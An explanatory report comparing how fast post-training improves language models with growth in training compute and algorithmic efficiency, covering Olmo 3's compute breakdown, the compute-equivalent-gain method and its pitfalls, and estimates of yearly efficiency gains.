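# How fast post-training improves AI models, compared with compute scaling and algorithmic progress

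## What is being compared, and why does the speed of each matter?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve for three reasons. Developers train them with more computation. Researchers find better methods and data, so the same computation yields a more capable model. After the main training run, developers and outsiders improve the model further by training it on worked examples, rewarding it for correct answers, or connecting it to tools and other software. This last kind of work is called post-training.

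People increasingly credit post-training for improvements in AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI capabilities and risks with the help of over 100 experts. According to heise online's news article about the review, *AI Safety Report 2026*, work on capabilities increasingly concentrates on refinement after the initial training. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, attributed most of the improvement in versions 3.6 and 3.7 of its Claude model to post-training, as quoted in Interconnects' newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*.

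It is harder to say whether post-training also improves models faster than compute scaling and algorithmic progress do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected estimates of progress for its Gradient Updates newsletter and concluded that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a reliable trend.

### How a current model is made

Developers rarely publish how much computing each stage of training takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their data, code and intermediate versions, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) that each stage took. The table covers the "Think" variant of the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.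 Think is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The shares in the table are calculated from the GPU-hours. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Stage | What happens | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict the next token in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code | 1,050,000 | 86% |
| Mid-training | The same exercise, in two runs of 100 billion tokens each, on selected data rich in maths and code | 29,000 | 2.4% |
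| Long-context extension | Training on long documents, so that the model can handle about 65,000 tokens at once | 23,500 | 1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate some 2.25 million example answers, most with their reasoning written out | 18,100 | 1.5% |
| Preference tuning | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 660 | 0.05% |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that score well | 95,900 | 7.9% |

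A training stage's cost is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. Mid-training raised Olmo's average on a set of maths tests from 48.4 to 69.7 and its coding average from 29.8 to 39.7, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. The long-context stage then lowered the maths average to 61.4. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning appears to have had a larger effect. The base model scored 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the fine-tuned model scored 95.6. But the team ran the two tests under different conditions, allowing up to 32,768 tokens of output in the second, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of fine-tuning.

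The later stages are easier to compare because Ettinger and colleagues tested them all the same way. On AIME 2025, a hard maths contest, the score rose from 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 70.7 after preference tuning and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it fell from 37.0 to 34.4, then rose to 47.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it barely changed (85.3, 85.2, 85.4). The team then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which raised the AIME 2025 score to 78.1 and the IFBench score to 68.1. Performance had not levelled off when the team stopped for lack of compute.

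Reinforcement learning uses a lot of energy because the model has to write the answers it learns from. One group of GPUs, the generator, produced attempts that averaged over 10,000 tokens each. A second group, the trainer, adjusted the model according to how the attempts scored, and sat idle about three-quarters of the time waiting for new attempts. Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy in Think's own post-training (preference tuning and reinforcement learning) to the generator. Post-training the Think variant took 17 times as much energy as it did for its sibling "Instruct", which answers without the long chain of thought.

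These figures cover only the final runs, so they understate the compute that went into post-training. Across the Olmo 3 family, 82% of GPU-hours went into experiments, failed runs and other development work. The fraction was above 91% for every post-training stage and 68.5% for pre-training. With development included, reinforcement learning took 17% of all compute. The team also used 4.9 million hours on a different, not directly comparable type of GPU to generate training data. Many of the example answers came from other companies' reasoning models, and Olmo's figures exclude the compute used to train those models.

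Post-training made up a much smaller share of the total for an older model, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pre-training, 119,000 of context extension and 5,000 of post-training, so post-training was about 0.2% of the total. A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about a reasoning model it had trained from the same base. Two developers are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between 0.2% for V3 and more than 9% for Olmo 3 Think gives some idea of how much reasoning training can add to the total.

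A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but the system around it can keep improving. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for doing this and sorts them into five types: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, take notes and retry), ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Teaching a model to use a calculator and a search engine took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Some techniques need no training but use more compute per answer. Asking a model to think step by step used about ten times as much, and one elaborate scaffold for programming problems used about 80 times as much.

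### Two meanings of post-training

For a developer, post-training means the later stages of its own training, but sources disagree about where those stages begin. Interconnects counts everything after most of pre-training, including mid-training, whereas Ettinger and colleagues treat mid-training as part of building the base model. The definition affects how much improvement is attributed to post-training. For example, Interconnects reports that the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a smaller open model, rose from 35 to 48 between two versions without changes to most of the pre-training. If some of that gain came from mid-training, a definition that excludes mid-training would attribute less than 13 points to post-training.

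Davidson and colleagues have something else in mind: enhancements that people can add to a finished model, whether or not they built it. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, put limits on the idea. For them an enhancement may cost at most 10% of the original training run and may make answers at most 100 times as expensive. They call these numbers very arbitrary, and Olmo 3 shows why that matters. Its fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together took 10.4% of the GPU-hours behind its base model, which puts a fairly ordinary reasoning recipe just outside the definition. (GPU-hours overstate the arithmetic here, given all those idle trainers.)

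In practice, these sources of progress differ in who can pursue them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Fine-tuning at 1% of that cost would take $500,000, and at about 0.001%, the lowest share in their survey, it would take $500. A new prompt or scaffold requires some labour and makes answers more expensive to generate. So a rate of progress measured inside a large laboratory, with its computing clusters and reinforcement learning, need not hold for outsiders working on a downloaded model, and vice versa.

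People also disagree about what post-training does to a model. Interconnects argues that it mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. The best evidence for this is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems improves models more than supervised training on millions of examples. But in other work, fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million maths examples kept raising scores, which looks more like teaching new abilities. It is hard to tell which is happening, because a skill that seems new may have been somewhere in the pre-training data. The answer matters for speed because, if post-training mainly draws out existing abilities, gains on any one base model should eventually stop, and a bigger base model would allow further gains.

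### Compute, efficiency and units of speed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Inference compute is what the trained model uses each time it answers. A model uses roughly ten times as much inference compute to write a 10,000-token answer as a 1,000-token one, while its training compute stays the same.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. (Epoch AI prefers "software progress", since much of it may come from better data.) Effective compute combines algorithmic progress with compute scaling by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP in 2024. In 2025 it uses four times as much compute, and its methods are three times as efficient, so matching the 2024 model would take a third of the original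 compute. The new model's effective compute is 3 × 4 × 10^24, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is how much the developer would have needed to get the same result with 2024 methods. A post-training gain can be included in the same multiplication once it is converted to a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement.

The definition assumes that a better method reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, but Epoch points to evidence that some of the most important methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, causes a different problem because it can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without helping the developer go beyond the model being copied.

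Authors quote speeds in three units: the growth factor per year, the doubling time, and the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Something that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in t months. Setting that equal to 2 gives a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log g months. The number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of g.

| Factor a year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over three years |
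|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 0.30 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 27 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1,000 |

When two sources of progress act together, their yearly factors multiply and their orders of magnitude add. In the example above, 4 × 3 = 12 and 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08. Doubling times can't be multiplied or added this way. Doubling times of 6 months and 7.6 months combine to about 3.3 months. Differences that look small also compound quickly, so estimates of 3x and 10x a year are a factor of 37 apart after three years.

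### Three trends that look alike

Lifland and colleagues present the problem as a grid, with models on one axis and techniques on the other. The version below uses invented numbers for effective compute. New models multiply it by 12, as in the example, and each year's new post-training techniques multiply it by a further 2.

| | Model of 2024 | Model of 2025 | Model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques of 2024 | 1 | 12 | 144 |
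| Techniques of 2025 | 2 | 24 | 288 |
| Techniques of 2026 | 4 | 48 | 576 |

In the left-hand column, one model stays the same while the techniques get newer, giving 1, 2, 4. In the top row, the techniques stay fixed while the models change, giving 1, 12, 144. Both change along the diagonal, giving 1, 24, 576. The public sees the diagonal, because a new model normally arrives with new post-training. Benchmark scores from successive releases therefore can't show how fast post-training alone improves a model. Measuring that requires applying new techniques to an old model. DeepSeek did this when it built R1 on V3's base, and so did the Olmo team with its extra 21 days, but both are single steps by the original developer.

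Real grids would also be less regular. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps bigger models more than smaller ones. But Lifland and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than the older GPT-3.5 did.

The speed of each trend matters for a different reason. Growth in training compute determines how soon a more capable model arrives, but only a few companies can afford to build such a model, and they can test it before release. Algorithmic progress lets more developers reach the same capability. Epoch AI points out that when the compute needed for a capability falls several-fold a year, other developers soon catch up with the leader, and much smaller actors can eventually train an equally capable model themselves.

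Post-training progress affects models that have already passed their safety tests. A safety test measures what a model can do on one day, with the prompts, tools and scaffolds the testers had. Afterwards, people keep finding ways to get more out of the same parameters. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can test it again or restrict access, provided it knows roughly how often to check. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public or stolen, and this concern led Lifland and colleagues to study post-training progress. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, where protective measures are triggered below the level of capability considered dangerous. How wide the buffer must be depends on how fast post-training improves existing models.

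The gains from enhancing a given base model presumably level off at some point. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible that any enhancement could bring GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming. It is much less clear how far a more capable base model could be from its own ceiling, and Davidson and colleagues left open how much the known techniques can add when combined.

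## How can a post-training gain be expressed as an amount of training compute?

Post-training techniques are hard to compare because researchers measure their gains on different tasks and in different units. One technique might add 10 percentage points on MATH, another might add 10 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and a third might cut a model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 10%. These numbers don't show which technique improves a model most. Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into an amount of training compute, called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because scaling research has found a strong relationship between a model's training compute and its general capability.

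### Calculating the gain

The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. The training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would reach p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*, again with optimal training.
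4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

An ideal study would carry out step 3 by training larger and larger models until one reached p*. That is very expensive, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Instead, they searched other people's papers for cases where a smaller model with the technique outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model used 20 times the compute and still scored lower, C′ must be more than 20 times C, so the CEG is greater than 20. This is why most of their values are lower bounds. Where the two models scored about the same, they used the ratio of the models' training compute as a rough estimate of the CEG. Where a paper included results for models without the technique at three or more sizes, they could also fit a curve and estimate C′ from it.

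A CEG applies to one benchmark and one family of models. More pre-training tends to help with many tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic, so a CEG of 5 on a maths test doesn't mean the technique is as useful overall as five times the training compute.

A CEG also measures a one-time gain rather than a yearly rate. A technique with a CEG of 5 is equivalent to a single fivefold increase in training compute, whereas training compute that grows fivefold a year increases by another factor of 5 the next year. Estimating a yearly rate from CEGs requires dates for the techniques and an assumption about how they combine, as in the trend that Lifland and colleagues later estimated.

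### Two worked examples

Karl Cobbe and colleagues worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on maths word problems. They had the model attempt 7,500 problems 100 times each, then trained a "verifier" on those attempts to judge whether a solution was correct. At test time the model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on the same problems in the ordinary way. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about 26, so the CEG is greater than 26. (175 divided by 6 is actually 29. The figure of 26 fits 6.7 billion parameters, which is presumably the model's exact size.)

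However, writing and rating 100 solutions with the smaller model took about 200 times as much inference compute as writing one. If compute per token rises in proportion to parameters, the small model and its verifier together used roughly seven times as much compute on each question as the large model answering once.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues later improved the verifier with process-based feedback, in which people mark every step of the reasoning and the verifier is trained on those marks. The older kind is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so it can reward bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Process-based feedback raised the score by about 8 points, from 52% to 60%. A model with roughly 200 times the compute and the older kind of verifier scored 72%, a gain of 20 points.

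To find C′, Davidson and colleagues assumed a log-linear relationship, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If 200 times as much compute adds 20 points, adding 8 points takes 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much. Each point corresponds to a factor of 200^(1/20), or about 1.3, so misjudging the gain by one point would change the answer to about 6 or 11. The CEG is again incomplete, because it leaves out the work of labeling 800,000 steps by hand, which would take more than 1,000 hours even at five seconds a label.

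Estimating a value between 52% and 72% is fairly safe, but the same method is much less reliable when the enhanced model outscores every plain model in the data. LATS is a scaffold that makes a model search through possible actions and reflect on its failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, GPT-3.5 scored 71 with LATS and 32 with an earlier scaffold. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with plain prompts, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute. At that rate, the 39-point gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because it is based on a line through two points.

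### The survey

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to techniques of all five types. The table gives the cases for which they could estimate a CEG.

| Type | Technique | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer) | >20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tools | Web browser (WebGPT) | >13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
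| Tools | Looking up similar text in a database (RETRO) | >43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | <3.3% | <1.1x |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | >26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5x to 50x |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | >9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS | >10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | 80x |
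| Solution choice | Verifier | >26 on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Solution choice | Process-based feedback | 8 on maths | 0.001% | Same as the older verifier |
| Solution choice | Choosing among thousands of programs (AlphaCode) | 6 on coding | 0.45% | <2x |
| Data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | 5 on science, >67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Data | Imitating a larger model's explanations (Orca) | 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
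| Data | Coding puzzles that the model wrote for itself | >22 on coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Data | Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | >3,900 on following instructions, >130 on some language tests, none on many | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains are equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x, and several to more than 20x. The one-time compute required is typically less than 1% of the original training compute. Tools and better fine-tuning data mostly leave inference compute unchanged, while verifiers and elaborate scaffolds can multiply it by 100 or more.

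These results come from models from 2020 to 2023, before reasoning models. Some of the techniques are now ordinary parts of training, as in Olmo 3 Think. So a gain measured on GPT-3 is weak evidence of how much the same technique would add to a current model, which may already include it.

When a technique uses more compute per answer, its CEG partly reflects the substitution of inference compute for training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that on a maths benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times the inference compute helped as much as somewhat more than 100 times the training compute. In a similar case from the survey, AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, did better with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem than with 9 billion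 parameters and 1,000 attempts. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the extra attempts had a CEG above 100, although the method was the same.

Policy writers have drawn different lessons from the survey. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized it as finding that 16 methods improve capabilities about as much as five times more pre-training resources would. This treats a figure that most techniques exceeded on selected benchmarks as an estimate of general capability gains. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the survey for the claim that enhancements are unlikely to make a model as capable as one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson and colleagues conclude that cheap enhancements can bring gains that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more compute. Their data can support that for particular benchmarks,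 but they didn't measure general capability.

### Benchmarks on which scaling barely helps

A high CEG can mean that a technique helps a lot, or that extra training compute helps very little. Under the log-linear formula, a technique that adds Δ points has a CEG of 10^(Δ/b), where b is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in compute. A 12-point gain therefore has a CEG of 10 if tenfold compute also adds 12 points, 1,000 if it adds 4 points, and a million if it adds 2.

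Something like this happened with Minerva. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM, a Google model, on scientific papers from which they had taken care not to strip the mathematical notation. They also used majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a CEG above 67 for the fine-tuning alone. The log-linear fit gives much larger numbers:

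| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university-level problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science knowledge) | 5 | 12 |

The same two techniques are estimated to be worth six times the training compute on one set of maths problems and 1.2 million times on another, a gap that is hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that PaLM's scores don't really scale in a straight line.

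The measure fails where larger models do worse. On Aqua, a set of algebra problems, a 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than a 52-billion-parameter one. Step-by-step prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gives it a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. Lifland and colleagues point out that a benchmark like this could also produce an infinite CEG, since no amount of extra compute would match the technique.

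Some very large values may be correct. Lifland and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently weak in areas such as mathematics or long-range planning, and that enhancements fix these weaknesses much better than scaling does. But one can't tell from the CEG alone whether a technique is powerful or scaling has stalled on the benchmark.

### Models with too little or too much training data

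The definition assumes that every model was trained compute-optimally, but many weren't. Google trained all sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which is 1.4 tokens per parameter for the largest. Later research recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest PaLM was therefore weaker than it could have been for its training compute, which made it easier for smaller models with a technique to beat it and so inflates the technique's CEG.

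Davidson and colleagues checked how much undertraining mattered for step-by-step prompting by making a second estimate with newer models. PaLM had given a CEG of 9 or more on several benchmarks, and 9 was the survey's headline figure for the technique. The newer models gave values between 1.2 and 2 on all seven benchmarks other than Aqua. Undertraining may not explain the whole difference, because the second set of tasks also involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where reasoning in steps helps most.

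The CEG could instead come out too low if someone added a technique to the larger Olmo 3 model and compared the result with an even larger, compute-optimal model. That Olmo model was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter, and compute-optimal training could presumably have reached the same performance with less compute.

Two of the survey's 13 estimates have a further problem because they compare models from different families. One is for Orca, a model that was trained on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint. The table's CEG of 10 therefore depends mostly on that guess.

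### Gains that change with scale

Tool use also favours larger models, as step-by-step prompting does, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn it at all. When a technique's benefit depends on model size, it has no single CEG. The gain can also be defined in two natural ways, which give different answers. The invented scores below show why.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
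|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| With the technique | 35 | 50 | 65 |

The technique raises the 10^24 FLOP model's score from 40 to 50. A plain model would need 10^25 FLOP to reach 50, so the CEG is 10. The gain can also be defined by how much compute the developer could save while keeping the score at 40. On a straight line between the points in the table, a model with the technique reaches 40 at about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain by this definition is only 4.6. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition but regard the second as equally valid.

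*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by treating the CEG as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. The usual single number is the value of f at one chosen C. The paper applies this only to pre-training methods. In its experiments, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

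A technique whose gain grows with scale can look like continuing progress even when nobody has discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large Transformers, all using the same recent design improvement, with two older designs. The efficiency of these models rose by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but didn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The same could happen with post-training if its gains grow with model size, so anyone reporting a yearly rate of CEG has to specify which base model and which older techniques it starts from.

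One also cannot simply multiply the CEGs of several techniques to get their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of a set of pre-training changes separately. The product of those gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9. Davidson and colleagues suspect that post-training enhancements have diminishing returns too, but found few papers that report both the separate and combined gains.

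### Tasks that a plain model can't do

Sometimes C′ doesn't exist. One team connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware documentation and a liquid-handling robot, and the system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. A model that can only produce text can't do this, however much compute went into its training. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for many scaffolds. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online.

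As a result, the survey leaves out some of the largest changes in what a model can do, including some of the most relevant to safety. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing scaffolds with each other instead, but they found little data for this in 2023.

The same difficulty affects other measures based on efficiency. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, reviewed ways of scoring them, including the cost of reaching a fixed score. That cost is finite only if the agent can reach the score at all, and METR sees some reason to think that new models typically reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which scoring 50% on a benchmark gets cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. An efficiency measure would show steady progress there, despite the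 unchanged best score.

### Selective reporting

Researchers who propose a technique choose which benchmarks to report and have an incentive to choose those where it does well. They are also more likely to include a comparison with larger models if it makes their method look good, and Davidson and colleagues could only estimate a CEG from papers that included such a comparison. The choice of measure can also greatly change the CEG. InstructGPT's CEG of more than 3,900 comes from asking people which answers they preferred, and its developers had trained it to produce answers that people prefer. On many standard language benchmarks, it showed little or no gain.

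Some papers report disappointing results. Toolformer was hardly better at translation even with a translation tool, and RETRO's database barely helped on two of four datasets. The survey's summary figures draw attention to the successes. Where a benchmark allowed several comparisons between models, Davidson and colleagues also generally kept the one with the highest CEG. That makes sense if every comparison gives a lower bound on a single true value, but if the gain varies with model size, this selects the size that benefited most.

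### Whether many noisy estimates help

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say they don't have high confidence in any individual estimate. They reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together. They add that experiments can identify the worst cases, such as benchmarks where scaling doesn't help, so researchers can correct or exclude them.

This argument is a reasonable defence of the survey's broadest finding, that cheap techniques often brought gains worth several times the training compute on the tasks they targeted, but a much weaker defence of any particular average. Averaging cancels random errors, and many of these errors are systematic. Undertrained baselines and favourable benchmarks push the estimates up, while lower bounds and the omission of tasks that plain models can't do push them down. Nobody has measured how far these errors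 offset each other.

Controlled experiments would help. Davidson and colleagues propose testing enhanced and plain models from the same family, trained compute-optimally, on benchmarks chosen in advance. Lifland and colleagues worry, more basically, that the definition becomes vague as the gains get larger. C′ could mean the compute needed if the developer only adds more chips, or the compute needed if the developer may also adjust the training method to suit the larger run. The difference is small for a factor of 2 but could be very large for a factor of 1,000.

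They see some value in CEG for small changes but tentatively recommend that future work mostly track raw performance, particularly over long periods. Raw scores avoid the conversion and its errors, but a gain in benchmark points can't be compared with growth in training compute unless someone also measures how many points the extra compute would have added.

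## How fast are training compute and pre-training efficiency growing?

The growth of training compute is fairly well established up to 2025, but estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2x to 60x a year, partly because researchers have measured different things under that name. Several of these estimates already include gains from post-training.

### Training compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows by 4 to 5x a year. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.2x, based on Epoch's data. Bengio and colleagues give about 5x for the most compute-intensive models and think the largest runs have now passed 10^26 FLOP. At these rates, compute doubles every five to six months.

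Developers rarely publish a FLOP count, so outsiders estimate it. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pre-training tokens come to about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs. When a company keeps its parameter and token counts secret, outsiders use cruder evidence, such as how many chips it used and for how long. The growth rate is the slope of a line fitted to many such estimates, plotted on a log scale against release dates.

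A new model can fall well below that line. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier and which performed about as well. OpenAI must have made up the difference with better methods, better data or more post-training, but the compute figures don't show which.

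It is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. Companies don't disclose the compute behind their leading closed models, and none of the studies discussed below includes a model from 2026. Most compute estimates also cover only pre-training, so they miss the growth of reinforcement learning. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch argued in 2025 that increasing lead times will slow compute growth.

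### Efficiency from a statistical model

Researchers infer efficiency gains from existing models rather than retraining last year's best model with this year's methods to measure the compute saved. They either fit an equation that links score, compute and date, or find the model that used the least compute to reach a given score at each date and draw a trend line through those models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for a model's prediction error L given its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

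L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a bigger model and a bigger dataset, so "effective" N and D grow exponentially each year even if the real N and D don't change. Compute is proportional to N times D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and preferred the ones that best predicted the error of models left out of the fit.

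The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually round to 3x. The estimate deliberately excludes post-training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two similar ones, a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3x from the falling price of running open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price-based estimate as 3.22x, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The agreement offers limited support because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based estimate measures the cost of using models, not training them.

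The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate with this equation, because compute grew and methods improved over the same years. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the gain from methods is counted as a gain from compute, and the estimate of efficiency growth is too low. If smaller laboratories have the better methods, the estimate is too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a correction by Parker Whitfill under which algorithmic progress could be an order of magnitude smaller.

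*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to get around this problem. Its first step puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. The second step assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k without mixing in better methods, Ho and colleagues (2025) looked only within families that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They had enough data for three, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

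That result is very sensitive to k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives 4.5x and LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 12x. Ho and colleagues don't know why the two families differ so much, and they trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less. It is well above the central estimates in earlier work, including *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Across the three families and their confidence intervals, the answer could be anywhere from 1x to 50x. Estimating k from all models with known compute instead gives about 3x, but this again confuses the effects of compute and methods, and the team expects it to underestimate progress. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20x.

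Unlike the 2024 study, this one includes much of the effect of post-training, because it uses scores from finished models. Every model that advanced the study's frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the study mostly omits enhancements added outside the model, because it excludes systems built to do well on one benchmark, such as the many scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks.

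### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates come from the other method. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into one index. For each score threshold, Scher found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute. The median across thresholds was 16x a year. The average was 57x when weighted by Scher's judgement of which thresholds were most informative, and the title rounds this up to 60×.

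Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls once someone has reached it. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best available capability for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easy to observe, but measuring frontier progress would require knowing what a 2023 training recipe would have achieved with 2025 compute, which nobody tried.

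Catch-up can be faster because followers, unlike the leader, can use distillation, copy methods that have become public, and aim at a target they know is reachable. On the other hand, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there could replace a very large amount of compute.

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 2x to 30,000x, depending on the threshold. The line for the 30,000x threshold begins with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less compute, because xAI had used a lot of compute and not because Anthropic had discovered a huge efficiency gain in that week. Treating Grok 4 and GPT-5 the same way would give an even more absurd result, since a fivefold saving in one month compounds to 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

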